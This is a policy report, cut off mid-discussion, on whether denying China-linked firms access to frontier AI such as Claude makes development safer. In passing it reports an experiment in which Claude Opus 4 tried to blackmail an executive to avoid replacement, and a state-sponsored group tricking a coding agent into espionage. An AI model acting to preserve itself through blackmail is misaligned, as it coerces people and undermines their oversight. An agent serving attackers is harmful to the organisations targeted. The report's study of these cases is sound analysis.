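# Whether restricting authoritarian-linked actors' access to AI makes its development safer

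## What is restricted, for whom and by what means

Some AI developers and governments refuse to supply advanced AI to companies and people linked to authoritarian states, above all China. For example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore would be barred from buying access to Claude, the family of AI models developed by the San Francisco company Anthropic. Anthropic does business in Singapore, but since September 2025 its terms have ruled out such sales because of who owns the buyer. This applies even if the subsidiary's staff all live in Singapore and want Claude only for payroll software. The Chinese payments group Ant is a real example of such a buyer. In July 2026 the Financial Times found that Ant had given employees corporate Claude accounts tied to its Singapore entity, as The Free Press Journal reported.

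People who work on AI policy disagree about whether refusing authoritarian-linked customers makes AI development safer. Supporters regard refusal as part of responsible development, while opponents think it divides research and sends those customers to less careful providers.

In this report, an access restriction is a rule that a company, government or research body uses to deny a class of people or organisations access to AI models, chips or research venues. An authoritarian-linked actor is a government, company or person located in, owned from or legally answerable to a state that the restricting party classes as authoritarian. No neutral body keeps a list of such states.

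### Hosted models and open weights

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that software uses to turn a user's input into an answer. Anthropic and its rival OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on servers that they or their cloud partners run. Customers send requests through a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send a question and receive the reply. Customers of these hosted models never hold the weights, and every request passes through those servers, where the supplier can record it, refuse it or close the account that sent it. Anthropic's contract, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to online terms, allows the company to suspend access "at any time without notice" if it reasonably believes that a customer is based in an unsupported region, or if the law requires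 it to.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file itself, so anyone with enough hardware can download it, run it and alter it without asking the developer again. Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, announced such a model, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, in July 2026. If Moonshot changed its mind, or a government ordered it to stop, the company could take the file off its own site but could do nothing about copies already downloaded. A supplier can therefore withdraw access only when that access is hosted.

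Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, look at the same fact from the buyer's side. In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), they warn that a government can cut off other countries' access to frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) within days, even if those countries are allies. They advise states without a frontier developer to keep open-weight models in case they lose access. They are concerned about allied countries, but a Chinese company can draw the same lesson.

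Hosted and open-weight models also differ in their safeguards against harmful use. Training adjusts a model's weights so that it tends to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a computer intrusion. Filters are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. Monitoring lets the developer detect patterns of abuse that no single request would reveal. A hosted model can have all three safeguards, but the file for an open-weight model includes only the results of training, which a user with some skill can undo by training the model further.

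### Four kinds of restriction

The most direct restriction is a company's terms of service. Anthropic's commercial terms incorporate its Supported Regions Policy, which lists the places where it offers Claude, and require customers to cooperate with requests to verify their identity. The penalty is losing the account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* page (2026), but that total covers all violations, most of which may be unrelated to geography. Terms of service apply to anyone in the world who wants to use the company's hosted models, but they do not stop a customer from going to another company or downloading open weights. Enforcement also depends on the company finding out who the customer really is.

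Government controls on models bind developers whether or not they agree. In the United States, the Commerce Department administers export rules that can cover AI models as well as goods. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic told prospective investors in its S-1, the filing that precedes a stock-market listing, that people of certain nationalities may need authorisation to see technology or source code even when they are inside the United States. The department used these powers in the June 2026 directive, which ordered Anthropic to deny its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to all foreign nationals. It lifted the directive around 1 July. Anthropic also told investors that future laws or orders might restrict it from serving customers associated with China. Its description of this as a future risk suggests that no general American rule yet requires it to refuse the Singapore subsidiary,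 which it does under its own policy. Government controls do not cover anything outside the government's jurisdiction, including models from foreign developers.

Chip export controls restrict access to the specialised processors needed, in very large numbers, to train a frontier model and serve it to millions of people. Since October 2022, the US government has required licences to export the most advanced of these processors, and the machines that make them, to China. The rules affect manufacturers such as Nvidia and their Chinese customers. They do not govern who may log in to Claude, and they cannot stop Chinese firms from designing their own chips.

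The value of access to an American model depends on how good the Chinese alternatives are, which depends partly on chips. The Decoder argued in *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* (2025) that Anthropic's rule might have a real effect in China only once training runs on advanced chips were much larger than Chinese hardware could support. Until then, it expected Chinese companies to keep using domestic models such as Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. On that view, restricting models does little unless the restrictions on chips also work.

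Research-venue rules restrict participation in conferences and journals rather than access to a product. Organisers decide whose papers and reviews to accept, and a large machine-learning conference such as NeurIPS can exclude institutions on a government's sanctions list. This affects researchers at those institutions, whatever they work on. They can still post their papers publicly online, but they lose the venue's peer review, meetings and prestige.

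### From OpenAI's block to the ownership rule

The first well-known restriction on Chinese use of a frontier model was based on customers' location. By mid-2024 OpenAI offered its services in more than 160 countries, but not in mainland China or Hong Kong. The Chinese government had also long blocked ChatGPT. Developers in China still reached OpenAI's API through proxies and servers abroad, as Chen reported for the South China Morning Post. In late June 2024 they received notices that this access would end. "We are taking additional steps to block API traffic" from unsupported regions, an OpenAI spokeswoman told BNN Bloomberg (2024), which also reported that the Chinese developers Alibaba and Zhipu AI were already posting invitations to switch to their products. The block took effect on 9 July. OpenAI gave no specific reason for it, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*.

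Blocking traffic from China does not stop a Chinese company whose traffic comes from Singapore. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic wrote in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* that firms from restricted regions had kept using its services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. It therefore barred organisations whose ownership structures subject them to control from a place where it does not sell, wherever they operate. The organisations barred under this ownership rule include those "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions".

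The word "indirectly" means that a parent in Shenzhen cannot avoid the restriction by putting a Cayman Islands holding company between itself and its Singapore office. "Includes" means that majority ownership is one example of control from an unsupported region and may not be the only one, so a firm with a 45% Chinese shareholder who appoints the board is not obviously exempt. The announcement gave no method for assessing chains of partial stakes. If a Chinese parent owns 60% of a holding company that owns 80% of a subsidiary, multiplying the stakes gives the parent 48%, which is below the majority threshold, but checking for a majority at each step puts the subsidiary under the parent's control. The test refers to the list of regions Anthropic does not support, which the company says it bases on legal, regulatory and security reasons. How a state governs its people is not itself a criterion,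 although Anthropic's justification is entirely about authoritarian states.

In that justification, Anthropic first argued that companies controlled by states like China can be legally ordered to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and would find it hard to resist whatever their staff might prefer. It then named three things that a subsidiary with access to Claude might do. The subsidiary might build applications that end up serving a hostile military or intelligence service, advance its parent's own AI through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model), or compete worldwide with technology companies from the United States and allied countries. The last is a commercial and strategic concern, and the announcement did not give the argument needed to link it to safety.

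The rule took effect immediately. The Decoder reported that it covers customers who reach Claude through a cloud service as well as those who buy directly. This greatly widens its reach, because 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through Amazon and Google, according to Reuters in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Press reports named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies likely to be affected.

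An Anthropic executive put the revenue lost by blocking sales to Chinese firms in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", speaking to the Financial Times in a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Each hundred million is about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which Reuters gives as nearly $4.6 billion, so the loss was real but bearable. The figure is the company's own estimate, and the executive conceded that some of the business would go to competitors.

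Anthropic told investors in autumn 2026 that customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms accounted for 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of the year. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33.2 billion that *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives as total revenue for the period. This estimate is much larger than the earlier figure, but it covers revenue already earned from customers identified as breaking any of the company's rules, of which the ownership rule is only one. Anthropic did not name the customers.

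TRT World, in *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), described the rule as the first public move by a major American AI firm to block customers for their foreign ownership. That is more accurate than Semafor's description of it as the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, since OpenAI had done so fourteen months earlier. The Information reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, like Anthropic, prohibits customers located in countries that the United States regards as adversaries. But Anthropic has described itself as the only frontier company that restricts firms under Chinese control, according to The Free Press Journal. If that is right, a Chinese-controlled subsidiary in Singapore that cannot buy Claude can still buy from OpenAI or Google.

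During 2026 Anthropic began enforcing the rule it had written. In April it started asking some customers for a government-issued photo ID and a picture of themselves. In July Ant's Singapore accounts were discovered, and Anthropic moved to close the routes that Chinese firms had been using. On 8 October Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced revised policies, effective 12 November. Russian outlets and Telegram channels took this for a new ban on employees of Russian companies. Meduza, in *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), compared the November version of the supported-regions page with the one from May and found them identical.

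According to Meduza's summary of the current rules, Anthropic excludes people who are physically in an unsupported region. It also excludes companies registered there and their employees, even those working in a supported country. Finally, it excludes companies in which people or organisations from an unsupported region hold a controlling stake, directly or indirectly. The 2025 majority test applied only to owners that were companies, so a Singapore start-up whose controlling shareholder is a businessman in Beijing now seems to be excluded too.

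None of the three parts depends on nationality, so a Chinese engineer who lives in London and works for a British firm should pass them all. But several users complained in October that Anthropic had closed their accounts after they verified their identity with Russian documents, as Meduza reported in *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). In November, some holders of Chinese passports lost access after a check and others kept it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). These reports come from the users themselves, and Anthropic had published no count of identity checks or closures by 12 November, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a passport was the reason for a closure or merely prompted a closer check of the user's location.

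### What "safer" can mean

"Safe AI development" has at least four meanings in this dispute, so the two sides often seem to contradict each other when they are talking about different things.

One meaning of "safer" is less misuse, with fewer people using AI to break into networks, build weapons, run surveillance or spread propaganda. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had tricked Anthropic's coding agent into doing most of the work of spying on about thirty organisations. A restriction that kept them from using Claude would have reduced misuse, provided they found nothing as good elsewhere.

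Restrictions could also give developers more time for safety work. A country's lead is the time between its best models and equally capable models from another country. A developer with a comfortable lead could, in principle, hold back a model for testing without fear that a rival will overtake it. A restriction helps if it slows the rival, for instance by preventing distillation, and the developer uses the extra time for safety work.

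Safety can also mean that more of the world's users are on models with working safeguards. The effect of a restriction then depends on which models people use after they are refused access. Or safety can mean that more safety knowledge is shared, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities, how to notice that it is deceiving its operators, and what has recently gone wrong in laboratories. A badly controlled model can do harm far from the country that built it, so under this definition Americans have some interest in Chinese engineers knowing these things too.

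A restriction can serve one of these aims and damage another. If the engineers at the Singapore subsidiary meant to train their parent company's model on Claude's answers, Anthropic's refusal protects the lead. If they only wanted payroll software, the refusal protects very little, and they may well turn to an open-weight model on their own servers, where no developer monitors for abuse. The June 2026 directive raised the same difficulty on a larger scale, because cutting off foreign users might increase adoption of open models, including Chinese ones, as Gordon (2026) suggested in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*.

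The conflict can arise even within a single aim. Anthropic caught the 2025 hacking campaign because the hackers used a hosted model, so the company could see their requests. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, they would probably have had a weaker tool at that date, but no developer would have been able to notice them.

Other restrictions involve different tradeoffs. Chip controls may lengthen the lead without causing any customers to stop using Claude. A rule that keeps Chinese researchers out of a conference does almost nothing to prevent misuse, because the papers are online anyway, but it may directly reduce shared knowledge. How much these effects matter depends partly on which harm a person fears most. Someone who expects the worst harm to come from developers losing control of a frontier model will care mainly about time and shared knowledge. A person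 responsible for defending a hospital's network has more reason to ask which model the next attacker will use and whether anyone will be monitoring its use.

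## The case that restriction is part of responsible development

Much of the public case for refusing authoritarian-linked customers comes from Anthropic, which has gone further than its American rivals in refusing them. The company gave a short version in September 2025, when it announced the ownership rule. Jack Clark, a co-founder, had put parts of it to Congress that June, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has developed it in interviews and essays. The argument has four premises and a conclusion, given here as far as possible in the company's words. The first three are the reasons it gave for the ownership rule:

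1. Companies under authoritarian control face "legal requirements that can compel them" to help the state, as Anthropic put it.
2. What they build with frontier models could "ultimately serve adversarial military and intelligence services".
3. They could also copy the models' abilities "through techniques like distillation".
4. A lead gives careful developers time. If the United States were two years ahead, Amodei told the podcast and newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025, it could perhaps "spend six months of those two years" on making its own systems safe.
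5. "Responsible AI companies can and should take decisive action", which for Anthropic includes withholding access.

Someone can reject one of these premises and still have grounds for some kind of restriction. The ownership rule depends mainly on the first two. If Beijing could not compel a Chinese-owned payroll office in Singapore, Anthropic could treat the office like any other customer and judge it by what it did with Claude. Ownership matters because the office's staff might be forced to help an intelligence service against their will.

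The copying premise supports a different rule, against selling to AI developers who would train on Claude's answers. The argument for this rule doesn't depend on compulsion, since a Chinese laboratory has ordinary commercial reasons to copy a better model. But copying affects safety only by narrowing the lead of the developers in front, so the argument also depends on the fourth premise and on those developers being more careful than their rivals. Otherwise, preventing copying would mainly protect Anthropic's business.

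The first two premises together do not quite justify a ban on Chinese-owned customers. In the same ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said it was "perfectly possible" to share AI's benefits with China without sharing its military capabilities. He suggested that a developer could sell Chinese users access to a model for drug development or energy research and block requests about hydrogen bombs or tracking nuclear submarines. Later that year, Anthropic adopted the ownership rule, which follows from Amodei's earlier position only if a developer often cannot tell a dangerous use from a harmless one by looking at the requests. That is plausible, since software for routing delivery drones may look much like software for routing military ones, but Anthropic's announcement did not argue for it.

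### What Chinese law requires

Anthropic did not name the legal requirements it had in mind. People who make this argument usually cite the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017). Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to demand this help, and Article 10 covers their work in China and abroad. Officers may enter restricted premises, question people, examine files and requisition communications equipment and buildings. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

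The law also limits the agencies, which must respect human rights and may not exceed their powers or leak trade secrets. Anyone may report or bring a complaint against officers who break these rules. In *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017), Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese security policy, doubted that these limits would help a company much. He wrote that the law does not explicitly allow anyone to refuse a request and has no procedure for suspending an improper one. It also leaves "intelligence" undefined and does not distinguish obstructing officers from failing to help them.

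Other scholars read the law more narrowly. Gu Bin, of Beijing Foreign Studies University, wrote in the Financial Times that Western fears were overblown and that Article 7 was "often misunderstood". *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (The Diplomat, 2019) reported this defence and rejected it. Gu argued that intelligence work under the law must be defensive. Jeremy Daum, who translates and annotates Chinese legislation, noted in 2024 that the penalties apply to obstruction, and doubted that Article 7 was meant to make people gather information for the state. He pointed to Article 11, which directs intelligence agencies towards foreign-linked conduct that endangers China's security, but still thought a direct request from the security services would be hard to resist.

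The important question for the ownership rule is whether the duty extends to foreign subsidiaries. The May 2017 draft listed enterprises among those who must help, while the final text mentions only organisations and citizens. Tanner took the deletion as a softening, but Hanna Carlsson, an analyst at the Swedish National China Centre, argued in *Kinas underrättelselag* (2025) that the drafters seem to have chosen a general word so that no type of organisation would escape. Since a company's nationality usually follows the seat of its parent, she thought the law could be read to cover whole Chinese corporate groups. A parent could instruct its foreign subsidiary to cooperate, and could make this easier by appointing Chinese citizens as managers. In an opinion that Huawei submitted in 2018, however, a Chinese law firm concluded that the company's foreign subsidiaries were outside the law's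 territorial jurisdiction, an answer in which Huawei had an obvious interest.

This disagreement may matter less than it appears. Carlsson thinks companies find it hard to refuse because of the balance of power between them and the party-state, and that the 2017 law mostly confirmed existing practice. Daum takes a similar view of direct requests. So the first premise holds up fairly well as a claim about power, although Anthropic's phrase "legal requirements" makes the law sound more settled than it is.

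The legal position is clearer in a war or a major crisis. China revised its national defence mobilisation law in August 2026, effective 1 October. Lianhe Zaobao's *特稿：中国《国防动员法》大修 理顺军地权责强化平战转换* (2026) described a system that involves companies and research institutes in converting economic strength into defence strength. The state can make companies adapt their work to defence needs and punish refusal with fines, detention or prosecution, according to Adevărul's *China își pune economia pe picior de război* (2026), which counts AI among the fields covered. These duties begin when the state orders mobilisation, so they are little guide to what a subsidiary faces in peacetime.

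An intelligence service that compelled one of Claude's customers to cooperate could work through the customer's account, or take over software that the customer built with Claude's help. It would not get the model's weights, and it could take the customer's own data whether or not the customer used Claude.

Chinese authorities can also compel people whom the ownership rule does not exclude. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) has warned that Chinese laws may compel Chinese employees of American firms in China to assist intelligence work. Carlsson adds that the authorities can put pressure on people abroad through relatives or property in China, even if those people are not Chinese citizens. If possible pressure were enough to justify refusing service, Anthropic would have to screen individuals by nationality and family ties. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the concern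 was about a form of government and that talented Chinese researchers were welcome. Ownership is therefore a rough measure of Beijing's leverage over a customer, and a rule based on it will wrongly bar some companies and miss others.

### Military use, copying and the lead

Anthropic supports the second premise by pointing to how the Chinese state already uses AI. Its policy paper *2028* (May 2026) says that the Chinese army was buying commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It also describes how security agencies in Xinjiang combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. The paper argues that frontier AI would make such repression much worse, because authoritarian rulers have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and enforcement, and AI could remove that need. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee,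 *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, said that China's "military-civil fusion" doctrine channels commercial AI into military and intelligence work.

This is good evidence about intentions. It also shows that the army has domestic models to work with, so the harm from a Chinese-owned company using Claude depends on how much better Claude is than those models and on whether a ban keeps state-linked users out.

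The third premise covers more than distillation, because a laboratory can also use a strong model for engineering work. In *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, his testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Clark (2025) reported a test in which Anthropic asked models to speed up the training of another AI model. DeepSeek's updated R1 achieved a median speed-up of 8.5%, Claude Opus 4 achieved 200% and an experienced human engineer achieved 400%. On those figures, a Chinese laboratory in mid-2025 had much to gain from using Claude for its research, even if it never trained on Claude's answers. But the test covered one kind of task, Anthropic ran it itself, and the models are now old.

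The fourth premise depends on how developers behave in a close race. Amodei argued in early 2025 that if the United States and China were neck and neck, each would find it rational to keep pushing ahead because of the economic and military value at stake. He agreed with opponents of American AI legislation that if the United States slowed down, China would overtake it, calling their argument "absolutely correct". Anthropic's 2026 paper adds that companies under pressure from a close rival may release models without prudent testing, and that governments may be reluctant to regulate.

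A country can stay ahead in AI by going faster, which leaves less time for testing, or by holding its rival back, which widens the gap without reducing that time. Amodei therefore tentatively thought export controls could partly reconcile staying ahead with being careful, though he said the approach might prove futile. He also thought a gap of more than two years was not feasible.

*2028* describes two possible outcomes. In one, American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models. Democracies use the time to set rules for frontier AI and have more influence in safety negotiations with Beijing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China quickly adopts them in its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap, adequate AI to much of the world. Anthropic offers these outcomes as illustrations and gives no probabilities.

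How long a developer can spend on safety without losing its lead depends on the size of that lead. A developer that spends six months of a 24-month lead on safety is still 18 months ahead, while one that starts with a 12-month lead is six months ahead. But Clark put DeepSeek about six months behind the American frontier on Anthropic's security tests in 2025, and in May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the American lead was "at least several months". A six-month pause could use up a lead of that size. The argument therefore depends on restrictions making the lead longer than it has recently been.

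Anthropic does not expect model restrictions alone to achieve this. It thinks Chinese laboratories have kept up by evading chip controls and exploiting American models, and that stopping both might secure the lead of 12 to 24 months. It does not estimate how much restricting model access would contribute by itself. Chhabra told the Senate that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most significant controllable factor. So even if the whole argument about the lead is right, refusing the Singapore subsidiary might add only a small part of those months.

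Clark argued that American developers should win the race, but called winning "necessary but not sufficient" because they also have to get safety right. In one experiment, Anthropic cast Claude Opus 4 as an assistant at a fictional company and let it read emails implying that an executive would soon replace it with another system and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude tried to blackmail the executive. Clark said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in tests, and concluded that Americans could manage such risks at home but not in China.

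The experiment does not show this, since the model that attempted blackmail was American. Clark had better evidence from a test of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1 refused four, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. The difference is real, but the test was small, and the Claude models still failed to refuse about half the questions.

There is also a legal reason to distinguish American developers from Chinese ones. A single law can bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as Amodei pointed out to ChinaTalk, so none of them need fear that their caution will help the others. No such authority covers both American and Chinese laboratories. But the power to bind domestic developers makes no one safer unless governments use it. In June 2026, Amodei was still asking in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for mandatory outside testing of frontier models and a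 government power to block dangerous releases. By September he was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down (Amodei, 2026).

### Complicity

The arguments for restriction so far depend on its effects. A separate argument is that a developer should not help a government repress people, whatever other suppliers do. Anthropic does not make this argument separately, but it comes close in *2028*, where it writes that if authoritarian governments prevail, "it will be no solace" that they did so using American computing power. Chhabra similarly told senators that America should not supply the models behind platforms that the Chinese Communist Party controls.

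Suppose a police contractor wants a model to sort intercepted messages and pick out dissidents. Anthropic refuses, and a week later the contractor gets work of the same quality from an open-weight model. If the only reason for refusing was to reduce surveillance, the refusal achieved almost nothing. This movement of users from a provider that restricts access to another provider is called displacement, and it is a serious problem for any argument based on effects. It does not refute the complicity argument, because the developer's reason for refusing was that it should not do this work itself. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative. A doctor who refuses to assist at an interrogation under torture has one, even if the prison can find another doctor.

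Displacement can still affect how much weight the argument should get. If the contractor moves to a system that nobody monitors and more people suffer as a result, the developer has avoided complicity but made the outcome worse. Someone who cares about both complicity and consequences then has to weigh one against the other.

The complicity argument also justifies a much narrower restriction than the ownership rule, because it applies only when there is a reasonably close connection between the product and the repression. It covers the police contractor but not a payroll office in Singapore, unless every company that Beijing could compel counts as part of its security apparatus. Because the argument holds even if refusal changes nothing, it can show that a responsible company might refuse, but not that refusal makes AI development safer.

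### Commercial interest

Critics suspect that Anthropic's argument is good for its business. The company's September 2025 statement gave them some grounds by listing commercial competition among the harms. Anthropic's *2028* asked the US government to promote exports of American AI and make distillation attacks clearly illegal. In testimony, Clark recommended stronger chip controls, but also promoted Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security agencies, and asked for ways for the government to buy directly from AI laboratories. Quartz described one of Amodei's essays as "a positioning statement" for the company. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* noted that his June 2026 essay appeared in the same week as a new Claude model, soon after Anthropic filed a draft for a stock-market listing.

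Anthropic's defenders can point out that it gave up sales under a rule that, by its own account, its competitors had not adopted. According to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026), Amodei said in January 2026 that the company had "almost never lost a deal" to Chinese rivals, which would mean it had few current sales to protect from them. He has also asked for binding rules on his own industry, including letting the government stop a release.

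These replies make it unlikely that the rule was meant to raise revenue quickly, but they do not rule out a longer-term commercial interest. A company that seldom loses to Chinese rivals today has good reason to stop them from learning from its models, and an established company can often bear the cost of regulation more easily than a new one. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping rules to its own advantage.

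Anthropic's premises, such as Beijing's ability to compel a subsidiary, could be true even if the company had a commercial motive. The motive matters most where outsiders have to take Anthropic's word, such as on its revenue losses and its unpublished tests of Chinese models. Those claims deserve less weight until someone without a stake in the result has checked them.

### Trust in democratic governments

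The argument also seems to assume that democratic governments will use AI well. Critics have pointed to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company that helps the US immigration agency ICE track migrants, as The Decoder reported. Anyone who accepts the complicity argument has to question these sales as well as sales to a Chinese police contractor. The June 2026 directive also cut off citizens of allied democracies, so people outside the United States cannot assume that an American lead will serve them.

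Amodei thinks democracies could misuse AI too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He proposed banning domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and ending government bulk purchases of personal data for surveillance. He also wanted people facing government action to have AI at least as capable as the government's. His proposed coalition would share chips among member democracies and deny them to adversaries, and members would have to adopt similar safeguards. In an earlier essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments.

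The case for restriction depends on the claim that courts, elections and a free press generally make abuses easier to expose and reverse than they are under one-party rule. Most people in democracies would probably accept that. The case doesn't require democracies to always use AI well. But AI may weaken those same checks, as Amodei himself warns, and most of the safeguards he recommends are still proposals. If the United States gains a long lead before adopting them, everyone, including its own citizens, will be relying on the restraint of whoever holds office.

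## The case that restriction makes AI less safe

Opponents of access restrictions include a Brazilian government adviser, two American foreign-policy writers, scholars of international relations and the Chinese government. They have no single spokesman comparable to Anthropic, and they often object to different rules. Some of their arguments apply to any rule that keeps Chinese companies away from American models, while others apply only to rules as broad as the June 2026 directive, which covered users in Paris and São Paulo as well as Shanghai. Someone whose only complaint is that allies lost access could support Anthropic's ownership rule without contradiction.

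### Losing sight of users

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) gives a detailed version of the displacement argument. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, was writing about proposals to restrict open-weight models, not bans on particular owners or nationalities, but much of his reasoning also applies to such bans. He argues that people who lose access to a model still want one, so some secretly use unapproved tools, some rely more on foreign cloud services, and some switch to providers outside Western regulation. Activity therefore moves from places where someone can audit at least part of it to places where hardly anyone can.

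He compares three policy regimes:

- A government restricts access and offers nothing in its place. Demand goes to unmonitored machines, offshore providers and smugglers, and regulators see less than before.
- A government restricts access but also supports a monitored, subsidised cloud service. More users stay where auditing is feasible, though people determined to avoid oversight still leave.
- Anyone can download a model's weights, but the chips that run it contain tamper-resistant parts that verify whether users are following agreed rules.

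Gomes prefers the hardware controls, which manufacturers would mostly have to build into new chips. He concedes that the system would not cover older chips for years and that governments could abuse it. Anthropic's ownership rule looks more like simple restriction, since a Chinese-owned firm gets nothing in place of Claude. A version of Claude limited to drug development or energy research, which Amodei once thought possible, would be closer to the monitored service.

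Gomes's evidence shows that people evade prohibitions, but it doesn't measure how many moved from a monitored model to an unmonitored one. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% said that their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools, but those employees were breaking their own employers' rules. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, but the smugglers wanted hardware. Gomes also compares open weights to encryption software, which the US government failed to contain in the 1990s because anyone could copy it. That comparison doesn't apply to Claude, because customers never receive a copy of its weights.

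Displacement makes the world less safe only if the user finds a good enough substitute with weaker safeguards. The original developer must also have had a reasonable chance of noticing misuse, and losing that chance must matter more than denying the user a better tool. Supporters of restriction can dispute this last condition, since a hacking group with a weaker model may get into fewer networks. Gomes accepts that limiting access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but thinks displacement may cancel the gain when the people refused access have no supervised alternative.

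The argument does apply to the ownership rule, but the number of users involved may be small, since Chinese-owned firms could already use domestic models. Broader rules affect more people. Lo (2026), a South China Morning Post columnist, reports in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* that Goldman Sachs in April 2026 and JPMorgan Chase in June stopped their Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic's models, based on a strict reading of Anthropic's terms. Both banks are American, so the obstacle was their staff's location. Lo predicted that most foreigners without access to the best American models would switch to Chinese ones that were "good enough" and much cheaper.

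### Helping the rival

Alvin Graylin, a fellow at Stanford, and Jon Rosenwasser, a former chief financial officer in the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, think that denying access defeats its own purpose. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), they argue that it speeds up Chinese developers and teaches everyone else not to rely on American suppliers.

They base the claim about speed on chip controls, writing that the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed after three years of tightening. They suggest that the controls may have caused this by forcing China to build a cheaper, self-sufficient industry and then give its models away. The narrowing does not show that the controls caused it, because the gap might have narrowed faster without them. Anthropic instead attributes the narrowing to Chinese laboratories evading the controls and copying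 American models. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* also criticizes restriction but accepts that export controls may buy time.

One of Graylin and Rosenwasser's examples complicates their argument. When Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying it because it wanted them to buy Chinese chips, even though the H200 was better than any of those. If China pursues self-reliance even when American products are available, lifting restrictions might do little to slow that effort. Critics of restriction could answer that Beijing adopted this policy because it had learned from earlier controls not to depend on American suppliers. Either way, the claim holds only if the money, customers and determination that Chinese developers gain from restrictions help them more than the loss of technology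 hurts them.

The evidence about American reliability is more direct. When the June directive arrived, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Lo. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone. The next day the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted its own model as having no export-control risk.

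Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was a coincidence. But nobody trains a competitive model overnight, so the directive can only have affected the timing and the marketing. The marketing still shows that sellers expected customers to worry about losing access. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, called doubts about the United States as a partner and its companies as suppliers "justified".

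Much of Graylin and Rosenwasser's concern is that American businesses will be harmed by losing customers. Losing them harms safety only if they choose less careful suppliers, or if American safety rules lose influence abroad. Supporters of restriction can answer that a government should accept some lost trust to keep a dangerous cyber capability from hostile users. Graylin and Rosenwasser agree that this argument deserves consideration, since a model as good at hacking as Mythos could give an attacker real advantages if its safeguards failed.

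Almost none of the reliability argument applies to the ownership rule, because the rule does not affect a Brazilian bank's access. Just Security's main objection does not apply either, because it concerns proposals to stop American developers from publishing open weights. Just Security expects those proposals would send universities and start-ups around the world to Chinese models without slowing China. The claim that denying China access speeds up its AI development does apply, because a Chinese company that cannot buy Claude has more reason to pay for a domestic model, but this is probably a minor influence compared with Beijing's chip policy.

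### Dividing safety knowledge

A method for detecting deception by AI models is what economists would call a public good. If a laboratory in San Francisco invents one, it loses nothing directly, and may gain, when a laboratory in Hangzhou uses it too. Dividing researchers by country means fewer people benefit from such methods.

Governments have acted on this reasoning before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

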